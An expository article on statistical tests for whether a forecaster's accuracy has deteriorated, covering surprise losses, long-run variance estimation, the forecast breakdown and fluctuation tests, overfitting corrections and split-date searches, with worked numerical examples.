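# Testing whether a forecaster's record has deteriorated: forecast breakdown and fluctuation tests

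## What a forecast record shows and the three questions to ask of it

A forecast record is a dated list of predictions and the outcomes that followed. Central banks keep such records for inflation and growth, and weather services keep them for rain. Traditional methods of forecast evaluation use averages over the whole record to measure how large the errors were, or whether they were smaller than a competitor's. These averages are a poor guide when performance changes over time. For example, Rossi (2021), *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, plots forecasts of US output growth, three quarters ahead, from the Federal Reserve and from a panel of professional forecasters. Both were roughly on target between 2003 and 2007, then substantially underestimated the depth of the recession. A single average for the whole decade would not describe either period. The econometricians Barbara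 Rossi and Raffaella Giacomini developed several of the best-known tests for this kind of change.

### Losses in and out of sample

All of these tests start from forecast errors, and most turn each error into a loss, a number that measures how bad the forecast was. The most common loss is the squared error. If the forecast was 2% and the outcome was 5%, the loss is 9. For yes-or-no predictions, the loss can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The choice of loss matters because a record can get worse on one loss and stay level on another. For example, if every temperature forecast within 5 degrees counts as a hit, typical errors can grow from 1 degree to 3 without changing the hit rate, even though the squared error rises ninefold.

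Many forecasts come from a model with parameters estimated from past data. The model's in-sample loss is its loss on that same data, and its out-of-sample loss is its loss on an outcome not used in the estimation. In-sample losses tend to be lower because estimation picks the parameter values that make them small, so a gap between the two can exist even when nothing in the world has changed.

The in-sample data depend on how often the forecaster re-estimates the model, and Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, allow for three schemes. With 100 months of data, a first fitting window of 60 months and a forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to) of one month, there are 40 out-of-sample forecasts.

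- Under the fixed scheme the forecaster fits the model once, on months 1 to 60, and uses it for all 40 forecasts.
- Under the rolling scheme she refits every month on the latest 60 months, so the forecast she makes in month 80 rests on months 21 to 80.
- Under the recursive scheme she refits on everything so far, which in month 80 means months 1 to 80.

The fixed scheme suits questions about performance before and after a particular date. Rolling and recursive fitting imitate a forecaster who keeps adapting and so may recover from a change after which a fixed model would keep making errors.

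A forecaster need not have published those 40 forecasts at the time. Researchers often reconstruct a record afterwards by fitting the model at each date using only earlier data. Rossi stresses that the predictors must then be exactly those available at the time of each forecast. Statistical offices revise their figures, so the GDP figure for December 2000 that a researcher downloads a year later may differ from the one a forecaster had at the time.

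### False alarms, missed changes and serial correlation

A forecaster's losses vary by chance, so readers of a record need a test to tell real deterioration from bad luck. The size of a test is how often it signals deterioration when there is none, and its power is how often it detects deterioration that has occurred. Statisticians usually fix the intended size, most often at 5%, and then look for the most powerful test.

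The usual test divides an average by its standard error and rejects the hypothesis of no difference when the ratio passes a critical value, 1.96 in either direction for a 5% test. The standard error is easy to get wrong when losses are correlated. Suppose a record holds 100 losses, each with a variance of 1. If they are independent, the variance of their average is 1/100 and the standard error is 0.10. If instead neighbouring losses have a correlation of 0.5 and losses further apart have none, a bad month tends to be followed by another, and the 100 losses carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. The variance of the average rises to about 2/100 and the standard error to 0.14. A test that still uses 0.10 will raise false alarms on about 17% of records that have not deteriorated, instead of the intended 5%.

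The 2 in that calculation is the long-run variance. Writing γ₀ for the ordinary variance of the losses and γₖ for the covariance between losses k periods apart,

long-run variance = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

which in the example comes to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

Correlation of this sort is normal even for an excellent forecaster. If she predicts inflation every month, three months ahead, an oil shock in April spoils her forecasts for April, May and June, because she made all three before April. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, give the general rule that, under squared-error loss, the errors of the best possible forecast q steps ahead should be correlated over at most q − 1 periods. The errors of real forecasts are often correlated over more periods than that.

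The long-run variance is hard to estimate from a finite record because it is a sum of infinitely many covariances. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, simulated regressions on 200 observations and applied the textbook correction, which counts covariances over only about five lags. A test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so 11.4% of the time when serial correlation was moderate and 18.0% when it was strong. Counting 19 lags and adjusting the critical values reduced these rates to 7.9% and 10.8%. These changes make the variance estimate noisier and so reduce the test's power, though they found the loss to be small.

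When losses are very persistent and the record is short, such repairs stop working. Coroneo and Iacone show that the standard test of equal accuracy loses power as the dependence grows and, past a certain point, rejects the hypothesis of equal accuracy even when it is true. Naive benchmarks, such as a constant forecast, tend to have persistent errors, so it can be harder to show that a good forecaster beats a poor benchmark than that she beats a rival who is nearly as good.

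### Why test the losses and not the parameters

Econometricians have many tests for structural breaks, meaning changes in the parameters of a model. Rossi argues against using these tests to judge whether a forecaster's performance has worsened, and her examples are small enough to check by hand.

Let an outcome y depend on last period's value of a predictor x:

yₜ = βₜxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where x and the noise ε are independent, have mean zero, and may have variances that change over time. The forecaster ignores x and always predicts zero. Her expected squared error is

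β² × (variance of x) + (variance of ε).

For example, if β = 1, x has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, the expected squared error is 1² × 4 + 1 = 5. If β later doubles to 2 while the variance of x falls to 1, the expected squared error is 2² × 1 + 1, which is still 5. With enough data, a test for a break in β would detect the doubling, even though the forecasts are as good as they were.

If β and the noise variance both stay at 1 while the variance of x rises from 1 to 4, the expected squared error rises from 2 to 5. The forecasts become much worse, but a test for a break in β has nothing to detect because the relation between x and y has not changed. A break in the parameters is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in performance.

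Comparisons between two forecasters behave the same way. In an example that Rossi takes from her earlier work with Giacomini, one forecaster estimates β from a rolling window and the other predicts zero. Suppose the estimate centres on b = 1 with a variance of v = 0.2, the true β has dropped to 0.6, and the current value of x is 1. Using the old estimate adds (0.6 − 1)² + 0.2 = 0.36 to the expected squared error, on top of the unavoidable noise. Predicting zero adds 0.6², which is also 0.36. The two forecasters stay tied as long as β equals (b² + v)/2b, with b and v updating as the window moves. In the opposite case β never changes, one forecaster knows it, and the other predicts the recent average of y. With a long window the informed forecaster's lead is roughly β² times the variance of x, so it shrinks whenever x varies less.

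A simulation by the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry suggests that large parameter changes can also be harmless for a more ordinary reason than such cancellations, namely that they leave the long-run means of the data unchanged. In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008), they generated two series that each depend on the previous values of both. When they shifted all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 error standard deviations but kept the long-run means in place, the data were almost identical to the baseline. Moving only the long-run means, by just three standard deviations, changed the data drastically. This fits Hendry and Clements's earlier *Economic Forecasting* (2001), which lists nine sources of forecast error and ranks shifts in levels and trends as the most damaging.

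Working with losses is also practical because parameters are often unavailable. Survey forecasts contain much human judgement, and nobody can test them for a structural break, but calculating a loss requires only the forecast and the outcome. Parameter tests are still useful. Rossi cites Diebold's argument that forecast tests may waste power when the aim is to examine one specific feature of a model. Giacomini and Rossi concede that structural break tests have more power than their own test against permanent breaks, but theirs can do better against recurring breaks that the model ignores.

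### The three questions

*Is the forecaster worse than its own past?* *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) defines a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance significantly worse than in-sample performance. Its test averages the surprise losses, which are the out-of-sample losses minus the average in-sample loss. The definition formalised what Clements and Hendry had called forecast failure. Clements and Hendry distinguish failed forecasts from poor ones, which are worse than a rival's or below some outside standard. Forecasts of a very volatile series can be poor throughout without failing in this sense.

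A survey panel, or any other forecaster without a known model, has no in-sample loss to compare its forecast losses with. The comparison has to be with an earlier stretch of its own record, called the reference period. Clements and Hendry include this case when they define forecast failure as a significant decline relative to either the model's past fit or an earlier forecast record.

*Is it worse than a rival at some time?* The test now uses the loss differential, which is one forecaster's loss minus the other's on the same outcome. For example, suppose that 100 differentials are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that one forecaster is worse by an average of 0.9 during 20 consecutive periods and equal to the rival otherwise. The average over the whole record is 0.18 and its standard error is 0.10, giving a ratio of 1.8, below the critical value of 1.96. Over the 20 periods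 alone, the ratio is 4.0. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) makes the general point that a test on the whole-record average loses more power the shorter the stretch in which the forecasters differ. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test for such cases. It compares the largest rolling-window average of the differential with a higher critical value, because a search over many windows will find some large averages by chance.

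*Is it biased in stretches that cancel out?* Rossi describes a forecaster who always predicts a country's average growth rate. Suppose growth averages 2%, with 4% in expansions and 0% in recessions. The errors are then +2 in expansions and −2 in recessions. If the record contains equally many of each, the errors average to zero and a conventional bias test would find no bias. Comparing early and late squared errors wouldn't detect the problem either, since the squared error is 4 in every year. The pattern is visible only in the signed errors, in date order. *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, by Sekhposyan and Rossi, provides a test that works whether or not the forecasting model is known. It checks whether the errors were predictable in each rolling window and uses the largest result.

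A rejection supports a different conclusion in each case, usually a narrower one than users would like. Casini and Perron (2018) point out in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that losses can change simply because the shocks hitting the economy have become larger or smaller, so a detected breakdown is not by itself a reason to abandon the model.

| Question | Test | Data it needs | What a rejection means |
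|---|---|---|---|
| Is the forecaster worse than its own past? | Forecast breakdown test | Out-of-sample losses, plus the model's losses on the data used to fit it | The average loss has risen above the in-sample level by more than chance would explain. The cause remains open. |
| Is it worse than a rival at some time? | Fluctuation test | Both forecasters' losses on the same outcomes, in date order; no access to their models | The two did not perform equally well throughout. Neither need have been good. |
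| Is it biased in stretches that cancel out? | Fluctuation rationality test | The forecasts and outcomes themselves, in date order | In at least one stretch the errors were off-centre or moved with the forecast, so a user could have corrected for them. |

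## Testing whether forecasts are worse than the model's past fit

The forecast breakdown test compares a model's forecast errors with its errors on the data used to fit it. It is calculated like a textbook one-sided t-test, except that the standard error depends on how often the forecaster refits the model, and fitting makes the in-sample errors misleadingly small, which matters in short samples.

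Suppose an analyst has 150 months of data and forecasts one month ahead using a linear model with three estimated coefficients. She fits the model on the first 100 months and never refits it. The average squared error is 1.00 over those 100 months and 1.40 over the next 50. She wants to know whether chance could explain the 40% increase.

### From losses to a test statistic

Giacomini and Rossi begin by splitting a sample of T observations into m in-sample and n out-of-sample observations. For forecasts τ periods ahead,

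n = T − m − τ + 1.

The example has 50 forecasts at a horizon of one month. At a horizon of three months it would have 48, because the first forecast, made at the end of month 100, would be for month 103.

The analyst then computes the surprise loss of each forecast, with L̄(t) as the average loss in the fitting window at date t:

SL(t+τ) = L(t+τ) − L̄(t).

Under the fixed scheme, L̄ is the same for every forecast, while under the rolling and recursive schemes it changes each time the forecaster refits the model. The example uses the fixed scheme with L̄ = 1.00, so a month with a squared error of 3.1 has a surprise loss of 2.1, and a month with a squared error of 0.2 has a surprise loss of −0.8. The 50 surprise losses average 1.40 − 1.00 = 0.40.

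The test statistic is

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂,

where σ̂² is an estimate of the variance of the numerator. If nothing has changed and the samples are large, t has approximately a standard normal distribution, and a 5% test signals a breakdown when t exceeds 1.645. The critical value is below the 1.96 of a two-sided test because only a rise in losses counts as a breakdown. Giacomini and Rossi do allow for cases where a fall matters too. An investor who decides how much risk to take from the past accuracy of her return forecasts will have taken too little if they turn out more accurate than she assumed. She would want the two-sided version.

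The null hypothesis is that the average surprise loss has an expected value of zero for every choice of m and n, which amounts to a constant expected loss. The expectation refers to the loss at the parameter values the estimates would approach with unlimited data. The model can be incorrect at those values, as long as its expected loss is the same before and after the split. Giacomini and Rossi regard this consistency as a minimal requirement for a forecasting model.

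The normal approximation rests on several assumptions. The dependence between observations must fade as the time between them grows. This excludes random walks, but the distribution of the predictors may change over time. The estimates must come from a standard method, such as least squares or maximum likelihood, and must converge to constant values under the null hypothesis. The loss must be a smooth function of the parameters, as squared error is. This excludes a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, although Giacomini and Rossi point to work by McCracken that relaxes this condition.

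The test also assumes that the losses have finite moments of an order above four, so under squared-error loss the forecast errors need finite moments of an order above eight. Financial returns with occasional enormous moves may well violate this assumption. Finally, the theory lets m and n grow together in a stable proportion, so it offers little guidance for a record with 1,000 in-sample observations and six forecasts.

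### The standard error under each scheme

For the fixed scheme the variance takes only a few lines. Write Ω for the long-run variance of the losses. The average of the n forecast losses has a variance of Ω/n, and the average of the m in-sample losses has a variance of Ω/m. In large samples the two averages are nearly independent, so their difference has a variance of Ω/n + Ω/m. Multiplying by n, because the numerator of t contains √n, gives

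σ² = Ω(1 + n/m).

Let Ω be 2 in the example. Independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1 would produce this value, since the square of such an error has a variance of 2. Then σ̂² = 2 × 1.5 = 3 and

t = √50 × 0.40 / √3 = 2.83 / 1.73 = 1.63.

The test statistic is just under the 5% critical value of 1.645, with a p-value of 5.1%. An analyst who forgot that the in-sample average is an estimate would divide by √2, get 2.00 and report a breakdown.

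Under the rolling and recursive schemes, the same observation can enter the comparison both as a forecast loss and later as part of a fitting window. Giacomini and Rossi derive a factor λ for each scheme, so that σ² = λΩ.

| Scheme | λ | λ when m = 100, n = 50 | λ when m = 50, n = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 + n/m | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Rolling, n < m | 1 − (n/m)²/3 | 0.92 | – |
| Rolling, n ≥ m | 2m/(3n) | – | 0.22 |
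| Recursive | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rolling factor becomes very small in long records. With m = 50 and n = 150, the loss on an observation from the middle of the record is added once, when the forecaster predicts it. The observation then stays in the fitting window for 50 months, and each month its loss is subtracted with a weight of 1/50. If refitting hardly changes that loss, the subtractions cancel the addition. Only the first 50 and last 50 observations then keep any weight, so the statistic behaves like a comparison between the two ends of the record. Under the recursive scheme, the cancellation and the extra noise from the in-sample averages offset each other in large samples, which leaves a factor of 1.

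The simplest version of the test estimates Ω from the n out-of-sample losses alone, using covariances up to a limited number of lags and usually giving longer lags less weight. Suppose the forecasts in the example got worse because the variance of the noise rose from 1 to 1.4. The squared errors after the split then have a variance of 2 × 1.4² = 3.92, so the estimate of Ω will tend to be near 3.92 instead of 2, and t drops to about 1.17.

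The simplest version also assumes that the covariance between two losses depends only on the time between them. When that is doubtful, for example because volatility differs between decades, Giacomini and Rossi provide a longer version that uses all T losses. The analyst subtracts the overall mean from each loss, multiplies the difference by a weight that depends on the scheme, and computes the long-run variance of the weighted series. Under the fixed scheme, the weights are −n/m for in-sample losses and 1 for out-of-sample losses, or −0.5 and 1 in the example. If every loss has a variance of 2 and there is no serial correlation, the result is (100 × 0.25 × 2 + 50 × 1 × 2)/50 = 3, the same as before.

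### When the analyst can ignore estimation error

These formulas treat the model's parameters as known, although the forecaster only has estimates. This is harmless in the most common case, where she estimates the parameters by minimising squared errors and also judges the forecasts by squared errors. The expected loss is then at its minimum near the estimates, so a small mistake in a parameter hardly changes it. For example, if the true mean of a series is 2 and she predicts 2.1, the expected squared error rises by only 0.1² = 0.01. Giacomini and Rossi prove that when the same loss is used for estimation and evaluation, the effect of estimation error on the variance disappears in large samples.

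When a model is estimated with one loss function and its forecasts are evaluated with another, the expected evaluation loss can have a slope at the estimated parameters, so a small estimation error has a larger effect on it. A typical case is least-squares forecasts evaluated with an asymmetric loss that penalizes predicting too little more than predicting too much. The error affects both the in-sample and the out-of-sample losses, and the effects cancel if the expected slope is the same at every date. They do not cancel if, for example, a predictor averages 1 in the fitting window and 3 afterwards, because an error in its coefficient then affects the out-of-sample loss about three times as much as the in-sample loss. Giacomini and Rossi recommend checking case by case whether the expected slope is constant.

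If the condition fails, the analyst needs the general estimator,

σ̂² = (T/n)(V_LL + V_hh + 2V_Lh).

V_LL is the long-run variance of the weighted losses, as in the longer version above. V_hh is the variance from estimating the parameters, and V_Lh is the covariance between the two. To estimate V_hh for a least-squares model, the analyst starts by multiplying each predictor by the model's residual at each observation, then scales these products by how strongly the surprise losses respond to a change in each coefficient.

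### Why in-sample fit flatters the model

Estimation error also affects the numerator of t, where it matters even when the two losses are the same. The simplest case is a series that equals a constant μ plus noise with variance σ² (not to be confused with the variance of the test's numerator). The forecaster estimates μ with the average of m past observations, and the estimate's error has variance σ²/m.

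Out of sample, this miss adds to the noise, so the expected squared error is σ² + σ²/m. In sample, it lowers the error. The sample average minimizes the sum of squared deviations in its own sample, making that sum smaller than the sum around μ by m times the squared miss. This reduction is σ² on average, so the expected squared error per observation is σ² − σ²/m. The expected squared error is therefore 2σ²/m higher out of sample than in sample, even though nothing has changed.

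In a linear model each further coefficient adds the same amount, as long as the noise has a constant variance and the predictors behave in the forecast period as they did in the fitting window. With k coefficients the gap is 2kσ²/m. Since the numerator of t is √n times the average surprise loss, the amount to subtract from it is

c = 2kσ²√n/m,

and the corrected statistic is (√n × average surprise loss − c)/σ̂.

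In the example k = 3 and σ² = 1, so the gap is 0.06 and c = 6 × 7.07/100 = 0.42. The corrected statistic is (2.83 − 0.42)/1.73 = 1.39, with a p-value of 8.3%, so the evidence of a breakdown, which was borderline before the correction, is now weaker. Giacomini and Rossi point out that the correction is equivalent to raising the in-sample loss by the penalty in Akaike's information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models with different numbers of parameters. In the example, this means comparing 1.40 with 1.00 × (1 + 2 × 3/100) = 1.06.

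The rolling scheme uses the same c. Under the recursive scheme the fitting window keeps growing and the gap shrinks with it, so the formula becomes

c = 2kσ² ln(1 + n/m)/√n,

which gives 0.34 in the example. If the average surprise loss were also 0.40 under these schemes, the rolling statistic would fall from 2.09 to 1.78 and the recursive one from 2.00 to 1.76. Both would still signal a breakdown at 5% when the fixed scheme does not. Refitting would normally change the surprise losses as well, so this is only a comparison of the formulas, but it does show why an analyst should settle on a scheme before she looks at the results.

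When the noise variance varies with the predictors, kσ² is the wrong measure of estimation error. Giacomini and Rossi replace it with the trace (the sum of the diagonal elements) of (X′X/T)V̂, where X is the matrix of predictors and V̂ is a robust estimate of the variance of √T times the full-sample coefficient estimates.

The correction shrinks as samples grow, because √n/m goes to zero when m and n rise together. With three coefficients and σ² = 1, c is 0.85 when m and n are both 50 and 0.19 when both are 1,000. The correction becomes unreliable when k is large relative to m. With 30 coefficients and 100 observations, the formula gives a gap of 0.60, while an exact calculation for independent, normally distributed predictors with mean zero gives about 0.73. Comparing forecasts with past fit is of little use for a model flexible enough to fit its estimation data perfectly, because its in-sample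 loss is zero and any forecast error counts as a surprise loss.

### False alarms in simulations

To find out how often the test raises false alarms, Giacomini and Rossi simulated outcomes from a relation modelled on the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment:

y = 2.73 − 0.44 × (last month's u) + noise.

They generated 5,000 samples for each combination of m and n, fitted a linear model with two coefficients and forecast one month ahead. In their first experiment, u was independent random noise and the variance of the error was constant. Because the relation never changed, every rejection was a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of samples in which a 5% test rejected, before and after the overfitting correction. The tests used the version of the variance estimator that weights all T losses.

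| m, n | Fixed | Rolling | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 11.3 → 6.4 | 14.4 → 5.3 | 9.7 → 5.3 |
| 50, 150 | 16.8 → 9.5 | 49.2 → 6.8 | 12.8 → 6.5 |
| 100, 100 | 9.6 → 5.7 | 10.9 → 5.7 | 8.1 → 5.2 |
| 150, 150 | 6.9 → 5.8 | 8.7 → 5.3 | 6.5 → 5.3 |

The uncorrected test rejects too often when the fitting window is short. It did worst under the rolling scheme with 50 in-sample and 150 out-of-sample observations, where it raised a false alarm in almost half of the samples. With k = 2 and σ² = 1, the formulas above give c = 0.98. The rolling factor is 0.22, so the standard deviation of the numerator is √(0.22 × 2) = 0.67. The uncorrected statistic therefore centres on 1.47 instead of zero and should exceed 1.645 in about 43% of samples. Giacomini and Rossi found 44.0% with the simplest variance estimator. Under the fixed scheme the factor is 4, so the same c is only about a third of a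 standard deviation.

The correction removes most of the problem. With the simplest variance estimator, the corrected test was somewhat conservative, rejecting in 2.2% to 5.3% of samples across all nine combinations of m and n. The correction requires only one subtraction, so there is little reason to leave it out when the model is linear.

In their second experiment, Giacomini and Rossi used the actual US unemployment series for u and let the variance of the noise rise after large shocks, but still kept the coefficients constant. Elliott and Müller's test for unstable parameters, which had rejected about 5% of the time in the first experiment, now rejected in every sample for every combination of m and n. Giacomini and Rossi explain that most structural break tests cannot distinguish a change in the coefficients from a change in the distribution of the predictors. Their own test uses the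 same coefficient estimates on both sides of the comparison. With at least 100 in-sample observations, its corrected version rejected in 2.8% to 8.8% of the samples.

The exception was the fixed scheme with only 50 in-sample observations. With 50 forecasts, the test still rejected in 25.6% of samples after the correction. The likely reason is that the model was fitted to the low unemployment of the late 1990s and then used to forecast through the rise after 2001, since the series ended in August 2005. It had to extrapolate from a narrow range of unemployment rates, whereas the correction assumes that the predictors in the forecast period resemble those in the fitting window. An analyst with a short fitting window should compare the range of each predictor before and after the split. If the ranges differ a lot, a rejection may only mean that the model had too little data to estimate a coefficient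 precisely.

### Which kinds of deterioration the test detects

Giacomini and Rossi also simulated records in which something changed, with 5,000 samples for each setting. The forecasting model contained only a constant, and they split each record at the date of the first change, which a real analyst may not know.

The breakdown test had less power against a single permanent shift in the mean than either the Elliott–Müller test or a test of whether the forecast errors average zero, because it squares the errors. With m = n = 150, a noise variance of 1 and a shift of 0.5 under the fixed scheme, the average forecast error moves to 0.5, which is 4.3 standard errors from zero. The average squared error rises by only 0.5² = 0.25, and the breakdown statistic centres on about 1.25. An analyst mainly worried about a lasting shift in level would do better to test the errors themselves. The gap narrowed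 in a more complicated design, where the mean shifted again and the outcome then began to follow a predictor the model left out. The breakdown test also did better when the evaluation loss was asymmetric.

In records of 600 observations with m = 50, the ranking reversed when the mean switched back and forth every 50 periods, and the breakdown test with a rolling scheme had the highest power. Just after each switch, the fitting window contains only data from the previous regime, so the forecasts are badly wrong. By the time the window contains only data from the new regime, the mean switches again. If the mean alternates between −a and a, the forecast losses exceed the in-sample losses by about two thirds of a² on average. The rolling factor for this design is only 0.06, which makes even a small excess easier to detect.

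Part of that advantage may come from false alarms. The power curves are labelled with the uncorrected statistic, and with one coefficient, m = 50 and n = 550, overfitting alone would raise that statistic to about 2.7. By the same calculation as before, the test would then reject in roughly 85% of samples with no switching, so the height of the curve at small shifts is not good evidence of power. The result would probably hold after the correction, since a switch between −0.5 and 0.5 alone adds around 8 to the statistic.

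The tests differed most clearly when the variance of the noise changed, since only the breakdown test of the three had power to detect this. If the variance doubles from 1 to 2 after the split and m = n = 150, the breakdown statistic centres on about 3. The Elliott–Müller test and the test for zero average error miss the change because the mean of the series does not change. The breakdown test also rejected, though less often, when the variance rose and fell every 50 periods. It did not reject when the variance fell permanently, because it is one-sided.

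### Short spells and late breaks

Like any test on an average, this one can miss a short period of bad forecasts. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) makes this criticism with the example of a method that forecasts well from the mid-1980s, poorly from 2007 to 2012, and well again afterwards. If half the sample is used for estimation and half for prediction, the bad years may be too few to change the out-of-sample average much, even though a forecaster who had known about them would have revised her method.

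In the 150-month example, if the expected loss rises from 1.00 to 2.00 in ten of the 50 forecast months and stays at 1.00 in the other 40, the average surprise loss is 0.20 and the statistic is only 0.82.

A break late in the record can also distort the test's estimate of the long-run variance. Casini (2021), in *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference*, simulated the breakdown test under the fixed scheme, with a predictor whose coefficient changed after 80% of the sample. With nearly all the standard variance estimators, the test had essentially no power, however large the change. One variant gave the test some power, but that power did not rise steadily with the size of the break. Results were no better with samples of 400 and 800 observations. When there was no break, the test rejected far less often than the intended 5% with most of the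 standard estimators.

A noise-free artificial record shows how this can happen. Suppose m = n = 100, and every loss equals 1 through observation 160 and 1 + D afterwards. The average surprise loss is 0.4D. But the out-of-sample losses are below their mean for 60 periods and then above it for 40, which looks like strong serial correlation. The estimate of Ω is proportional to D², so σ̂ is proportional to D, and D cancels out of the statistic. With declining weights over 19 lags, t is 1.45 whether D is 1 or 100, so the test never rejects. With 4 lags, the number given by the n^(1/3) rule in Giacomini and Rossi's second experiment, t is 2.65.

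This conflicts with the usual advice for serially correlated losses, which is to include more lags to avoid false alarms. Automatic rules for choosing the number of lags can make the problem worse, because they tend to pick more when a series looks persistent. Casini proposes estimating the covariances locally, from observations close together in time, and then averaging them over the record, so that losses from before and after a break do not mix. In his simulations, this gave the breakdown test good power against the late break while keeping the false alarm rate reasonably close to 5%. In regressions with strongly persistent data, the basic version of his estimator produced too many false alarms, so he recommends filtering out most of the serial correlation first. He provides code in Matlab, R and Stata.

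An analyst who stays with a standard estimator can at least plot the losses in date order and compute the t-statistic with few lags and again with many. If the statistic falls sharply as she adds lags and the plot shows a jump near the end, a failure to reject is weak evidence that the forecasts have not deteriorated.

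## Looking for a deterioration whose date is unknown

The forecast breakdown test compares losses before and after a date that the analyst picks. In the 150-month example, she split the record at month 100 because she stopped fitting the model there, but the forecasts may have worsened in month 70 or month 130. *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) examines how much the results depend on this choice and proposes tests that search for the date.

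Under the fixed scheme, the breakdown test is a standard test for one change in an average. Suppose the analyst joins the m in-sample losses and the n out-of-sample losses into a single series. A Wald test for a change after month m divides the squared difference between the two averages by the variance of that difference, Ω(1/m + 1/n), where Ω is the long-run variance of the losses. The result equals the square of the breakdown statistic, as long as both use the same estimate of Ω. The analyst is therefore testing for a change after month m, whether or not she has reason to suspect that date.

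### What a wrong split costs

Suppose the expected loss is 1.00 for the first 100 months and 1.60 for the last 50, and Ω is 2. The table shows where the breakdown statistic is centred for four different splits.

| Split after month | Average loss before | Average loss after | Difference | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 2.45 |
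| 130 | 1.14 | 1.60 | 0.46 | 1.36 |

Only the correct split gives a value above 1.645, the 5% critical value. Splitting too early mixes good months into the later average, and splitting too late mixes bad months into the earlier average.

Dilution alone would not hide a large enough deterioration. But Perron and Yamamoto found that the test can become *less* likely to reject as the deterioration grows, for three reasons.

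The first is a change inside the fitting window. Suppose a series has mean −a for 50 months, a for the next 50 and −a for the last 50, plus noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who estimates a constant from the first 100 months gets roughly zero, which is off by a every month. The expected squared error is 1 + a² in both the first 100 months and the last 50, so there is no difference to detect, however large a is. In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations of this case, the test rejected in 7% of samples when a was 1 and in only 16% when a was 10.

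The second reason applies to models that use last month's outcome as a predictor. If the mean jumps from 0 to 10 inside the fitting window, last month's value predicts this month's well both before and after the jump, so least squares gives it a coefficient close to 1. The model then predicts roughly the same value as last month, and its only very large error comes in the month of the jump. With a jump of 5 at month 75 and a split at month 100, the test rejected in every sample when the model was just a constant, but in 2% of samples when the model also contained last month's outcome.

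The third is the estimate of Ω, which a shift in the average loss can inflate, as in the late-break example above. When the mean switched every 50 months and the split was at month 40, the test with no allowance for serial correlation rejected in every sample at a = 2.5. With the allowance, it rejected in 38% of samples at a = 2.5 and in none at a = 5.

### Why the fixed scheme is better for diagnosis

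Refitting helps a forecaster recover from a change, but it also removes the evidence of it. Suppose a coefficient jumps from 0 to 5 halfway through the record, and both the predictor and the noise have a variance of 1. Under the fixed scheme, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 26 and stays there. With a rolling window, it also rises to 26, but falls to 7.25 once half the window is data from after the change, and to 1 once all of it is. Under the recursive scheme, it falls more slowly and is still 7.25 at the end of the record. Refitting also brings data from after the change into the in-sample average, which moves that average closer to the out-of-sample one.

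Perron and Yamamoto therefore recommend the fixed scheme for all tests of this kind, even for a model that its users would refit in practice. Giacomini and Rossi found the rolling scheme most powerful against recurring shifts, but their simulations placed the split exactly at the first shift, which is the best case for the test. When Perron and Yamamoto moved the split to month 40, the rolling version rejected in 24% of samples with no change, and in 51% of such samples when the model contained a lagged outcome. False alarms therefore account for part of its apparent power here too.

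The recommendation changes the question, because a fixed-scheme test shows whether a model with frozen coefficients would have kept its accuracy. If the forecaster refitted the model every month and recovered within a year, her users received more accurate forecasts than the test suggests. To judge the forecasts users received, an analyst has to use the losses on those forecasts and accept the lower power.

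### Searching over split dates

The simplest remedy is to calculate the breakdown statistic for every split in a range and take the largest absolute value. Rossi and Inoue (2012) developed the theory for forecast tests in general in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*. They were worried about researchers who try several window sizes and report the one with the best result, and about those who try only one and miss predictive ability that another would have revealed. The exchange-rate studies they cite used windows ranging from 93 months to 104 quarters, or about 8 to 26 years.

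As in the fluctuation test, the search requires a higher critical value. For a two-sided 5% test at a known date, the critical value is 3.84 for the Wald statistic, or 1.96 for the breakdown statistic. For a search over the middle 70% of the record, these rise to about 8.8 and 2.97. An analyst who searched this range and still used 1.96 would raise a false alarm on roughly a third of stable records. Rossi and Inoue recommend leaving out 15% of the record at each end and fixing the range in advance, so that the analyst doesn't also search over ranges.

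In the example above, the search would find a value of around 2.45 near month 100, which is no longer significant. The average loss would have to rise by about 0.73 to be detected half the time, compared with 0.40 for a one-sided test with a known date.

The search also assumes a single change. If there are two, every split leaves good and bad months mixed on at least one side. Perron and Yamamoto propose three further tests, two of which address this problem.

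### The double sup-Wald test

A sup-Wald test calculates the Wald statistic for a change at every permitted date and takes the largest. The double version does this for several fitting windows. With 150 months and one-month-ahead forecasts, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Fit the model on months 1 to 30 and calculate the losses on its forecasts for months 31 to 150.
2. Calculate the Wald statistic for a change in the average of these 120 losses at each date, leaving out the first and last 10%, and keep the largest value. If the losses show serial correlation, use an estimate of Ω that allows for it.
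3. Repeat both steps with fitting windows of 31, 32 and so on up to 60 months.
4. Take the largest of the 31 results. For a 5% test the critical value is 12.78.

Leaving the in-sample losses out of the comparison avoids the problem that fitting makes them misleadingly small, and it allows for two changes instead of one. In the series that switches from −a to a and back, one of the fitting windows ends at month 50. Forecasts based on it have an expected squared error of 1 + 4a² for the next 50 months and 1 for the last 50, so the expected loss changes once, at month 100. This change is an improvement. All of Perron and Yamamoto's tests are two-sided, so after a rejection the analyst still has to check whether the losses rose or fell.

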